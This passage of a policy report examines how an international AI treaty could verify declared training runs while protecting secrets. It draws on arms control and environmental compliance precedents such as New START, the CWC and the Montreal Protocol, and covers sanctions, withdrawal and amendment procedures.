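Inspectors therefore need at least a one-in-three chance of catching a violation. If a secret AI project could produce a military lead worth 100, and the loss from getting caught were still 20, inspectors would need at least an 83% chance.

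A simple version of the security condition is that the inspected government must lose less from exposure than it gains from the agreement. Suppose the agreement is worth 6 to it, because it avoids an arms race, and the two sides are considering four levels of access:

| Access | Chance of detecting cheating | Security loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 15% | 0 | Too little detection |
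| Chip counts and electricity readings | 25% | 1 | Too little detection |
| A sample of computing records | 40% | 4 | Agreement possible |
| Full access to the work | 90% | 15 | Too much exposure |

Only sampling the records meets both conditions. If the building also housed military intelligence work, the harm from revealing secrets through sampling might be 9 instead of 4, and no level of access would meet both conditions.

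In the model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected state would lose nothing by allowing enough access. Better protection for secrets can therefore make an agreement possible when a demand for more inspections would end the talks.

Iraq is the clearest historical case. In the 1990s, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding Iraq's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam. At the same time, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. Iraq obstructed visits to these sites. Senior American officials took this as evidence of hidden weapons, but Iraq had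 suspended its programmes by 1996.

A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s, British officials opposed inspections because inspectors would see how far Britain's stocks of war material had dwindled, and France might then doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem because large warships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could track them without inspections. A government that has fallen behind in AI might similarly resist a chip count that would reveal how few it has. These few cases can't establish how often such fears prevent agreements, but they differ enough to suggest that the problem is common.

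### Where AI stands on two scales

Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. When outsiders can't easily tell military uses from civilian ones, inspectors have to look more closely. When armed forces and industry use a technology for many purposes, inspectors who look closely will also see many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe rated 24 military technologies on both scales and compared the ratings with the history of arms control:

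| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with several kinds of monitoring | Warships, tanks and aircraft: agreements relying on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology since 1970: no agreements |

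Limits on a technology can become easier to verify without inspections when its military and civilian versions become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, missiles sat in underground silos, while bigger space rockets still flew from open pads. American negotiators stopped demanding inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits.

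Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the worst group, which they call the "dead zone". Military AI will probably look like civilian AI, with any signs of its purpose hidden in the code, and both armies and companies will use it almost everywhere. They suggest regulating how states use AI instead of which AI systems they possess, although other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, are less pessimistic. They also consider a complete ban on military AI unworkable, but think states might verify narrower limits through intrusive inspections, visible features of weapons or restrictions on computing hardware.

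A duty to declare every training run above a compute threshold would avoid part of the difficulty, because inspectors wouldn't need to know whether a model was for military or civilian use. Coe and Vaynman make a similar point about the 1930s, when a ban on all motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a limit on military ones but might have harmed the civilian economy too much. A duty to declare training runs would be far less of a burden than a ban, since developers could still carry them out.

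AI would still be at the difficult end of the other scale. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026), chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, considers what an agreement between the United States and China on declaring training runs would require. He explains that inspectors might ask for chip inventories, the connections between chips, how heavily the owner uses them, network traffic and details of the training itself. They could then learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research. Large training runs therefore have more in common with warships than with cyber weapons, and an agreement would depend on restricting what inspectors see.

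### Managed access and confidentiality rules

Inspectors can check compliance without seeing everything in a building. Under the managed access rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), the host of a challenge inspection can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms at random. It can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed chemical is present. A host that withholds something must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way. Other agreements have restricted where inspectors can go. The 1953 Korean armistice, for example, confined them to designated ports of entry.

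These restrictions make cheating harder to detect. Suppose a data centre has 50 halls, one of which contains an undeclared training run, and inspectors may visit ten halls chosen at random. They have a 20% chance of choosing the right one, which is too low to deter the government in the first example. Suspicious inspectors may also treat covered screens as a sign of cheating.

Confidentiality rules cover what inspectors do with the information they collect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts sensitive information into three classes, and its staff sign secrecy agreements that last five years after they leave. The IAEA must "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty, quotes this clause as a precedent.

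Confidentiality rules are easy to adopt, but penalties can't undo a leak once a rival has learned a design, so companies may not want to take the risk. American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Disputes over biodefence and export controls also hurt the protocol, as Daley points out, so stronger confidentiality rules alone might not have saved it.

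### Missile flight data

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as its acceleration back to its engineers. A rival that receives these signals, called telemetry, can estimate how much weight the missile can carry and how many warheads it releases. START I banned nearly all encryption of telemetry and required each side to hand over recordings of its test flights. Under New START, the two sides exchanged recordings from an equal number of flights, at most five a year, and each side chose which of its own flights to share.

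The smaller exchange was acceptable partly because New START's limits depended less on telemetry, since inspectors could count the warheads on a missile directly. Russia also had reason to want it because Russia was developing new missiles while the United States was not, so a full exchange would have exposed more Russian secrets than American ones. The drawback was that neither government could request telemetry from the flight that interested it most.

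Parties to an AI agreement could similarly exchange detailed records of up to five training runs a year. This would teach each side's analysts what an ordinary run looks like and help them recognise an odd one. But a government would leave out any run it wanted to hide, so the exchange could only supplement inspections.

### Instruments that show only a yes or no

In the first round of talks on the INF Treaty, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of almost any missile facility at any time. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept such inspections themselves. In the second round they proposed access to a single factory and a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman argue that these narrower inspections helped make the treaty possible. Soviet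 leaders had also changed their minds, having decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power.

Nuclear warheads are a harder case because the radiation measurements that identify a warhead can also reveal its design. One solution is an information barrier, a device that compares the measurements with a reference and displays only a green or red light. The host may fear that the device secretly stores the data, while the inspector may fear that the host has rigged it to show green. Digital electronics make both fears worse because they can contain hidden code. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) therefore proposes an analogue barrier that would reject a fake warhead without revealing other data about its materials. The two sides could also build several identical devices and let the inspectors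 choose one to use and another to take apart.

These instruments can take years of joint engineering to develop. When one shows a red light, inspectors may not know whether the warhead is fake or the detector is faulty.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, written in 2026, describes a similar arrangement for data centres. Devices on the network cables record the traffic between servers, but the other side receives only signed hashes, short digital fingerprints that would expose any later change to the records. A secure computing environment checks the records, partly by rerunning some of the computations, and releases only the information that both sides agreed to in advance. Unlike attestation, this design is intended to work without chips that both governments trust.

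Some researchers hope that mathematics can replace much of this equipment. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An article in Lawfare suggests that privacy-preserving computation could let the United States and China verify a treaty without giving up their secrets, and Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, argue that zero-knowledge proofs can work even for the largest training runs. But the data-centre proposal would switch to such proofs only "if and when they become viable". *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) cites theoretical limits on quick checks of some computations that consult outside information, even when privacy isn't required.

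Even a perfect proof would cover only the computing that a developer declared. A company could prove that its declared run stayed below the threshold while training another model on unregistered chips.

### Tiers of disclosure

Treaties can also give different audiences different amounts of detail. An AI agreement might have three tiers:

| Who sees it | Treaty example | Possible AI equivalent | Cost |
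|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Total deployed warheads under New START | Number of training runs above the threshold | Outsiders can't check the total |
| Parties only | Locations of individual missiles | Sites, dates and chip-days | Each new party is another possible source of leaks |
| Inspectors only | A nuclear plant's detailed design | Computing logs and details of safety tests | Governments must trust the inspectors' conclusions |

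Even a national total can reveal a company's secrets if the country has only one frontier developer. The total is then that company's own figure, and competitors could use it to follow the company's progress from year to year. Under the treaty, such figures could be published as broad ranges, or a year late, while the parties receive the exact numbers.

The inspectors-only tier protects secrets best but convinces the fewest people, as METR's redacted reviews of Anthropic showed. In a treaty between rivals, each government would probably want some of its own nationals among the inspectors who see the full evidence. That would make the conclusions more credible but bring back the risk of spying.

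### When better analysis makes states share less

Daley accepts that new technology should make it easier to verify a treaty with less intrusion, but argues that it can also make states less willing to share data. AI systems that help inspectors find a forbidden training run can also infer other things from the records. A series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its machines are, especially when analysts combine it with satellite images, job advertisements and published research. A government must also consider what better systems might extract from the same records in ten years.

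Daley describes a feedback loop. A government that fears these inferences restricts the data it provides, so its rival becomes less certain that the government is complying. The rival then asks for more access or uses more powerful analysis, which makes the first government even more cautious. Opponents of the agreement in either country can use the remaining uncertainty to demand stricter monitoring.

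This argument is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's view that better satellites made missile limits possible during the Cold War. Satellites improved what a state could learn without its rival's cooperation, whereas Daley is mainly concerned with data that the rival must agree to hand over. The earlier example shows how analysis of shared data can either make an agreement possible or prevent one. If better software for analyzing chip counts and electricity readings raised the chance of detection from 25% to 40%, this modest level of access would be enough for an agreement. But if the software also raised the security loss from 1 to 7, the inspected government would lose more from the agreement than it gained.

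Daley's answer is "filterability". The evidence of compliance must be separable from other secrets, and the inspected state must be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. A promise from inspectors to ignore what they didn't need would not be enough. For AI, this could mean releasing only whether a site's chip-day accounts balance, deleting the raw records after a fixed time and limiting how often the other side may ask.

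The evidence that this can work is still thin. Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) adds a partial result with a design in which an AI auditor works inside a sealed part of a computer, examines private data and answers the verifier's questions without revealing the data. A limit on the number of questions caps leakage at about 80 bits per session, enough for ten characters of plain text. One session a day for a year could therefore leak 29,200 bits, or roughly 600 words. That is far less than a model's weights, but it could be enough to describe an important training method. The cap also depends on the sealed hardware, which a rival government might not trust.

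A way to prove compliance without revealing secrets can't create a shared interest in an agreement. A state that expects a small lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn its rivals about its training runs, however well the treaty protects its secrets.

### Three inspections or seven

Technical evidence can show how likely a monitoring system is to catch a violation, but not what likelihood is enough. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some suspicious events would need inspection. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven, down from 20 about two years earlier. According to Daley, three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

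An invented example shows why seismology couldn't settle how many inspections were needed. Suppose there are 70 suspicious events a year, five of them secret tests, and inspectors choose events at random. Three inspections would give a 20% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would give 42%. If a government gains 10 from a successful programme of secret tests and loses 20 if caught, deterrence requires a 33% chance of detection, so three inspections are too few. If it loses 50, a 17% chance is enough, and so are three inspections. The governments could therefore agree on every seismic measurement and still disagree about the number of inspections, because they disagreed about how much getting caught would hurt a cheat.

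The two sides never settled on a number, and they also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, where inspections would have mattered most.

Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, on which Daley draws, describes how politicians used real technical doubts in the debate over a test ban. A country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but how well this worked would depend on the rock, the construction and whether other signs revealed the test. Opponents of a ban assumed that nearly everything would go right for a country that cheated, while supporters stressed the difficulty of cheating and the consequences of getting caught.

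Gallagher gives most weight to domestic politics, whereas Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic disputes are so difficult only because each side refuses the access that would satisfy the other side's hawks. The 1963 talks partly support both views. Moscow's fear of espionage helps explain why it offered so few inspections, but a gap of four visits a year seems small enough that leaders with more domestic support might have closed it.

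The same argument could arise over AI, where cheats might split a training run among several companies instead of muffling an explosion. Daley proposes that experts test such possibilities under assumptions agreed in advance, disclose their funding, have independent teams repeat the work and publish the range of uncertainty. The parties could then write down what they consider adequate before anyone knows which side the results will favour. They might require at least a 50% chance of finding an undeclared run of 10²⁶ operations within two weeks of its start. The time limit matters as much as the percentage. The largest sites could finish such a run in about a month, so inspectors who needed two months would find a finished model that its owner could already have copied.

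## What happens when a party reports late, breaks the rules or leaves

If a report never arrives, or inspectors find an undeclared training run, the other parties must decide how to respond. Existing treaties give them different powers. Under the Montreal Protocol, parties can offer advice and money and, as a last resort, restrict trade. The Paris Agreement has a committee that cannot punish anyone, while nuclear safeguards cases can go to the UN Security Council. Under New START, each side's main response to missing data was to withhold its own.

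### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

A case can begin with a complaint from another party, a problem the secretariat notices in the data, or an admission by the government concerned. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), the secretariat forwards a complaint to that government within two weeks and gives it three months to reply. The secretariat must send the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint.

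The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee consists of ten parties elected for two years, with seats shared among the world's regions. It meets twice a year, tries to establish what went wrong when a party fails to comply, and recommends a response to the full meeting of the parties. Governments care who sits on it. In 2026 two Eastern European countries sought the same seat, and the Ozone Secretariat warned that the parties might have to hold the first vote in the Protocol's history, but the matter was settled by consensus.

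The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three possible responses, which are help such as money and training, formal cautions, and the suspension of specific rights under the treaty, including those concerning trade and funding. A government that has exceeded a limit normally submits a plan with yearly targets and the policies it will use to meet them. The parties then judge its progress against the plan.

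Most cases end long before anyone considers a suspension. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non‑Compliance Procedure* (2026) describes several from the committee's July meeting. Zambia appeared to have exceeded its limit on HFCs, but its officials found that they had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as separate ingredients. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had asked for an extension until 2035 to get back under its limit. The parties refused, and it submitted a plan to do so by 2027. Israel reported itself for consuming 4.33 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, against a limit of 1.60, after a wartime order lifted import limits for defence and medical equipment. Its consumption fell to 0.47 ODP tonnes the following year.

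Of the four parties that had failed to send their 2024 data on time, only Armenia had still not sent it. The committee asked Armenia to send the data by 15 September, and the secretariat agreed to send a reminder shortly before that date.

### Russia's case, from 1995 to 2002

The Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to stop producing and consuming CFCs by 1 January 1996, apart from a few exempted uses. In May 1995 the Russian government warned the other parties that it might miss this deadline. *Compliance and Transition* (Werksman, 1996) describes the expected breach as a very serious challenge to the Protocol, because Russia supplied these chemicals to a vast region. The Protocol's Implementation Committee treated the warning as an admission under its procedure, so the case began before Russia had broken any rule.

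The parties responded that December in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. They let Russia keep exporting the chemicals to Belarus, Ukraine and other industrialised former Soviet republics in the Commonwealth of Independent States, provided that nobody resold them elsewhere. They also recommended international aid, but Russia had to report on its progress every year. If those reports raised questions, donors were to withhold the money until Russia had resolved the questions with the committee.

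Russia consumed 13,955 ODP tonnes of ozone-depleting substances in 1996, none of it for exempted uses, and expected to remain in breach of the Montreal Protocol until at least 2000, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*. The Multilateral Fund serves developing countries, so Russia couldn't draw on it. For that reason, the Global Environment Facility (GEF) had opened an ozone programme for former communist states in 1995, according to an evaluation the GEF published. In October 1998 ten donor countries pledged a further $19 million to close Russia's CFC factories, edie reported in *Donors commit funds to close Russia’s CFC factories*.

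Russia missed its interim targets for 1999 and 2000 but shut down CFC production on 20 December 2000, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17* records. Seven companies shared $17.3 million in compensation. The World Bank paid them only after confirming the closures and planned to monitor the sites for another five years, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*. Russia's data for 2001 showed a complete phase-out, which the parties welcomed in *Decision XIV/35*.

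Russia finished its phase-out five years late, but the result was large for the money spent. The World Bank estimated that in 1998 Russia had half of the world's capacity to make CFCs and halons. Demand had probably also fallen with the Russian economy, so the result can't be attributed entirely to aid and pressure.

### North Korea and the first suspension

North Korea's case has gone further than any other. The country exceeded its HCFC limits in 2019 and promised to return to compliance by 2023. It kept to its plan in 2020 and 2022 but missed it in 2021, when it consumed 58.03 ODP tonnes against a limit of 58.00. It was supposed to stop producing HCFCs in 2023 but made 24.77 ODP tonnes that year, almost as much as in 2021.

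The committee asked North Korea for explanations or a new plan five times, and the parties issued it three cautions. In November 2025, under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12*, the parties suspended all HCFC trade with the country until it complies. They had never suspended a party's rights before.

The suspension affected hardly any trade, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea since 2021, although a few had imported small amounts from it in 2025. North Korea called the suspension wholly unacceptable and said that its plan had depended on equipment and technology that it never received. UN sanctions over its nuclear weapons had ended the aid projects. By July 2026 the secretariat had managed to meet an official from the country's mission in Thailand several times, and the committee was considering whether another government could act as a go-between.

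The parties knew about the breach only because North Korea had reported it. A government that expects to be penalized for reporting honest figures may stop reporting or send false ones, so a committee that relies on self-reporting has good reason to be patient.

### Why help and pressure work together

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a new refrigerator production line would cost $3 million with the old chemical and $3.8 million with a safer one, the Fund would pay the $0.8 million difference. It also pays for training and for officials to collect data. By October 2026 it had approved $174.5 million for first-stage HFC plans in 91 countries, and almost all parties had met their initial HFC targets, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

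Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade in the controlled chemicals with states that have not accepted its limits, which puts pressure on them to do so. Under the Ozone Secretariat's text of the article, a state that has not joined can avoid the restrictions only if it submits data and the parties find that it fully complies. Such rules are meant to encourage states to join and to stop outsiders from benefiting without sharing the effort, according to *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023). In a chapter on the Protocol's trade measures, Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about which of the measures' aims mattered most.

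A hypothetical example shows why combining trade limits with funding works. If complying would cost a country 10 and staying outside would cost it 6 in lost trade, it would stay outside. If the Fund paid 5 of the 10, joining would cost the country 5, which is less than the 6 it would lose by staying outside. Trade limits alone would have to inflict a loss of more than 10, and funding alone would have to cover the entire cost. The combination is also easier to defend politically. Poorer countries can accept trade limits more readily when someone is paying for the new equipment, and donors can be more confident that recipients will finish the job.

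Funding for developing countries may now be running short. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that the Protocol's expert panel had estimated these countries would need $1.23–1.69 billion, so the agreed sum is 41–57% of the estimate. The secretariat calls the sum adequate, but if the panel is right, more governments may be able to argue, as North Korea has, that their promises depended on help they did not receive.

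### Questions without penalties under the Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement, a team of experts first reviews each country's report against the common rules and suggests improvements. The team is not allowed to judge whether the country's climate target is ambitious enough. By 17 November 2026, experts had completed 112 reviews, according to the COP 31 Presidency's draft decision.

Other governments can then question the country in an open session. In the largest round so far, in June 2026, 37 countries presented their reports and received 148 questions, an average of four each, according to UN Climate Change's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). Only 25 parties asked any, so most governments have shown little more interest in each other's climate reports than BWC officials have in each other's forms.

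The compliance committee can open a case automatically when a party fails to submit a new target or a required report. If a report arrives but has serious and persistent flaws, the committee needs the government's consent to examine them. It can hold a dialogue with the party, recommend a plan or publish a finding that the party has not met an obligation, but it can't fine a party or suspend its rights.

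After opening its 208 cases in 2025, the committee wrote to the governments concerned and gave them extra time to reply. The UNFCCC reports what arrived next:

| | New climate targets | Compulsory reports | Optional reports from the poorest and small island states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 October 2025 and the March 2026 meeting | 75 | 13 | 9 |
| Between the March meeting and 10 July 2026 | 10 | 1 | 2 |

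The letters may have helped, but the annual climate conference in November 2025 fell within the first period, and governments like to have something to announce there. The same thing seems to have happened the following year, when the number of parties with new targets rose from 149 in July to 167 by 18 November, during the next conference. An AI agreement without penalties could use this by setting its reporting deadline a few weeks before ministers meet.

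The Kyoto Protocol's committee had more power. *New Generation of Environmental Noncompliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* classes the Kyoto procedure, like the Montreal Protocol's, as "classical", in contrast to the newer Paris model. In April 2008 the Kyoto committee barred Greece from trading emission allowances because its system for compiling emissions data was inadequate. Greece improved the system and regained its trading rights that November. The penalty worked quickly because Greece could fix the problem itself and wanted to trade again.

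### From the IAEA to the Security Council

When IAEA inspectors find a breach of safeguards, they report it to the agency's head, who passes it to the Board of Governors. The 35 governments on the board can demand that the state correct the breach, cut off technical help and report the case to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

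In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on a single occasion. Inspectors' samples suggested it had done so several times, and American satellite photographs showed what appeared to be hidden waste sites. After North Korea refused a special inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. China opposed sanctions, and the Council's resolution in May only urged North Korea to reconsider withdrawing and to cooperate.

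North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect, after talks with the United States. In 1994 the two governments agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme under IAEA monitoring, in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The freeze collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions only after the test.

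The inspections worked in 1992, and the referral to the Security Council put some pressure on North Korea, but the offer of fuel and reactors is what halted plutonium production for a time. An AI treaty that referred serious cases to the Security Council would face a harder problem, because the United States and China both have a veto there.

### What could serve as help and pressure for AI

An AI fund could pay for the meters, secure record-keeping and trained staff that a reporting duty requires. It should not pay for chips, because that would give governments a reason to build data centres to claim the money. The fund would mostly help countries that have little to report. The United States and China don't need the money, so the treaty would have to offer them something else.

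Access to chips is the most obvious source of pressure. Exporting governments could agree to allow unrestricted sales to parties that file their declarations and to restrict sales to those that don't. Chip makers would object to losing customers, and buyers would object to depending on a foreign government's goodwill. The American government might not want to give an international committee a say over its export controls. North Korea's ozone case also suggests that threatening to cut off trade has little effect where hardly any trade remains. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, so the threat would work on China only if the treaty first restored some of that access. It would become less effective as China made more chips of its own.

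Developers could offer the governments and companies of compliant parties early or cheaper use of their best models, which could be useful for smaller countries. But businesses and hospitals might come to rely on a model, and cutting them off because their government had missed a deadline would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The threat of losing access would also be weaker if a comparable model's weights were public.

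Governments would probably object least to sharing testing expertise. An established institute could lend engineers, run tests for a country without a laboratory and train its officials, much as the Montreal Protocol's agencies do. Security agencies would want to withhold some tests, because a good test of whether a model can help make a weapon also reveals which steps in making it are difficult. Withdrawing this help would be a mild penalty for a missing report, and it would be self-defeating if the country had failed to report because it lacked skilled staff.

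Restricting access to markets puts the strongest pressure on companies. The EU can already fine developers and restrict models that break its rules, and several large economies could agree to admit only models whose home government reports under the treaty. American developers would resist being shut out because their government failed to report. The US government would resist too, since President Trump threatened in August 2025 to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Exporting countries might also challenge the restrictions under trade law. The restrictions would not affect military projects that don't sell their models.

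The timetable would have to be much shorter than the Montreal Protocol's. North Korea first exceeded its limits in 2019, and the parties suspended trade six years later. An AI committee would need to be able to meet within days, order a company to preserve its records and ask for a short pause in a disputed training run while it established the facts. It could still be patient with clerical errors and countries that lack staff.

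### How New START's transparency ended

New START had no fund, trade measures or outside committee. Its transparency, which ended in stages, depended on each side wanting the other's data enough to share its own.

After inspections stopped in March 2020, the two governments kept exchanging data and notifications for almost three more years. FAS's *The Aftermath* reports that when Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, it said it would return only if the United States stopped supporting Ukraine, and that future arms talks must include France and Britain. Russia stopped sending data and notifications under the treaty, as well as missile flight data, and the United States then withheld its own. The US response was a lawful way to press Russia to return, but Russia didn't, and both sides were left with less information.

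American intelligence still provided a rough check. The State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the treaty's limits, although it judged in its 2024 report that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of that year. Inspections would have given American officials better evidence of whether it had.

By the time New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States had not formally answered Russia's offer to keep observing the treaty's limits. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, describes the first weeks afterwards. Trump called for a new and better treaty, and American officials said it should cover all Russian nuclear weapons and address China's growing arsenal. Russia's foreign minister said on 11 February that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. China said it would not join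 nuclear disarmament talks at this stage.

FAS estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if the two countries fully loaded every missile and bomber, though it considers this highly unlikely. It also thinks inspectors are unlikely to return soon. One of its researchers and Igor Morić of Princeton University have proposed that governments instead use their own and commercial satellites to count launchers and bombers under agreed rules.

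Russia's suspension shows how easily either rival can end an exchange of information over a dispute that has little to do with the weapons, in this case Ukraine. An AI agreement between the United States and China could fail in the same way over Taiwan or tariffs, even if both governments had filed every declaration correctly.

There is still a good case for making such agreements. New START's inspections ran for nine years and its data exchanges for twelve. Both countries made significant reductions during that time, and each could plan its forces around what it knew about the other's. The data also stayed useful after the exchanges stopped, because missiles and submarines remain in service for decades. Without it, neither government could have been as confident that the other was keeping to the limits, though the expense of building more weapons might have kept both within them anyway.

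AI records would lose their value much sooner. A two-year-old list of data centres would still help analysts, but an equally old list of training runs would describe models that developers had since replaced. If an exchange was missed, the parties would therefore get less use from earlier ones, and would need satellite images and trade records, which they could obtain without the other side's consent.

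### Leaving a treaty

Russia never formally withdrew from New START. Most treaties also let a party leave lawfully if it gives notice:

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | One year, after four years under its limits | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement | One year, after three years in force | The United States, in 2020 and 2026 |
| INF Treaty | Six months | The United States, in 2019 |
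| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea, in 2003, though governments dispute whether its withdrawal was valid |

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither side could demand one to settle the dispute. The United States gave notice in February 2019 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended that August. About two weeks later, the American military tested a formerly banned type of missile. Because the treaty had only two main parties and no working inspections, it could not continue once either party withdrew.

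The Paris Agreement has survived two American withdrawals. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined the following February under President Biden, and left again in January 2026 under President Trump. No other party has followed, and the remaining 194 still have to report, but they have lost an important source of information. Even before the second withdrawal took effect, the United States missed the April 2025 deadline for its yearly emissions inventory under the 1992 climate convention. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained the inventory through a freedom of information request and published it. Domestic law thus helped make public a document that the government had failed to submit on time under the treaty, which is a reason to write AI disclosure rules into national law as well as into treaties.

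Having many members helps an agreement survive when one leaves, but less so when that member holds most of what the agreement covers. If the United States left an AI treaty, China might see little reason to keep disclosing its own, much smaller share of the world's computing power.

Notice periods from missile treaties would also be too long for AI. A site with 100,000 chips could finish six training runs of 10²⁶ operations during the INF Treaty's six-month notice period. The parties could require a departing state to keep reporting and admitting inspectors until the day it leaves, and to submit a final chip register. They could also agree in advance on consequences for leaving. A state that left the Montreal Protocol would automatically face its limits on trade with non-parties. An AI treaty could do the same if chip-exporting governments agreed at the start to allow large chip exports only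 to parties. The United States would be the hardest member to keep in this way, because its own companies design most of those chips.

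## Updating obligations as technology changes

Parties can also stay in a treaty and change it. How long this takes depends mostly on whether each government has to ratify the change. The table lists six methods, roughly from fastest to slowest.

| Method | Approval needed | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance | None, since the secretariat issues it | Nobody; it explains existing duties | OPCW guidance on newly listed chemicals, seven weeks after the parties approved the listing |
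| Decision of the parties | Usually consensus | All parties, if the treaty gives them power over the subject | Paris reporting rules, adopted in December 2018 |
| Adjustment (Montreal Protocol) | Consensus or, as a last resort, a two-thirds vote with majorities of both developing and other countries | All parties | Faster CFC cuts, agreed in June 1990 and in force in March 1991 |
| Annex change (CWC) | No objection to the Executive Council's recommendation, or else approval by the conference | All parties | New nerve agents, approved in November 2019 and in force in June 2020 |
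| Amendment (Montreal Protocol) | Consensus or a two-thirds vote, then ratification | Only states that ratify it | Kigali Amendment, agreed in October 2016 and in force in January 2019 |
| New protocol | Negotiation, then ratification | Only states that join | Kyoto Protocol, agreed in December 1997 and in force in February 2005 |

### Adjusting and amending the Montreal Protocol

The original Montreal Protocol required industrialised countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. They made both changes through the protocol's adjustment procedure, so no government had to ratify them.

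Article 2 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties adjust the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers, and the weights used to add up the different chemicals. They must base the change on expert assessments, and the secretariat must circulate the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. The change normally binds all parties six months after the United Nations formally notifies them.

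The Montreal Protocol's voting rule for adjusting controls originally favoured big consumers, because the required two-thirds majority had to include countries that accounted for at least half of all consumption of the controlled chemicals. The 1990 London Amendment, published by the Ozone Secretariat, replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing and other countries. If an AI treaty weighted votes by compute, the United States could block any change alone. Requiring separate majorities of countries with and without frontier developers might not help much, because if the first group contained only the United States and China, both would have to agree.

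An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol can't add a new chemical, so the parties needed the 2016 Kigali Amendment to control HFCs. Manufacturers had replaced many ozone-depleting refrigerants with HFCs, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. By November 2025, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, compared with 197 for each earlier amendment. The other 29 parties still had no binding limit on HFCs.

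Under an AI treaty with similar rules, lowering a compute threshold would be an adjustment, but covering a new kind of work would require an amendment. Drafters could avoid some amendments by defining the covered work broadly. For example, a treaty that covered only pretraining, the first stage, when a model learns to predict text, would not apply to reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward the model for successful answers. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

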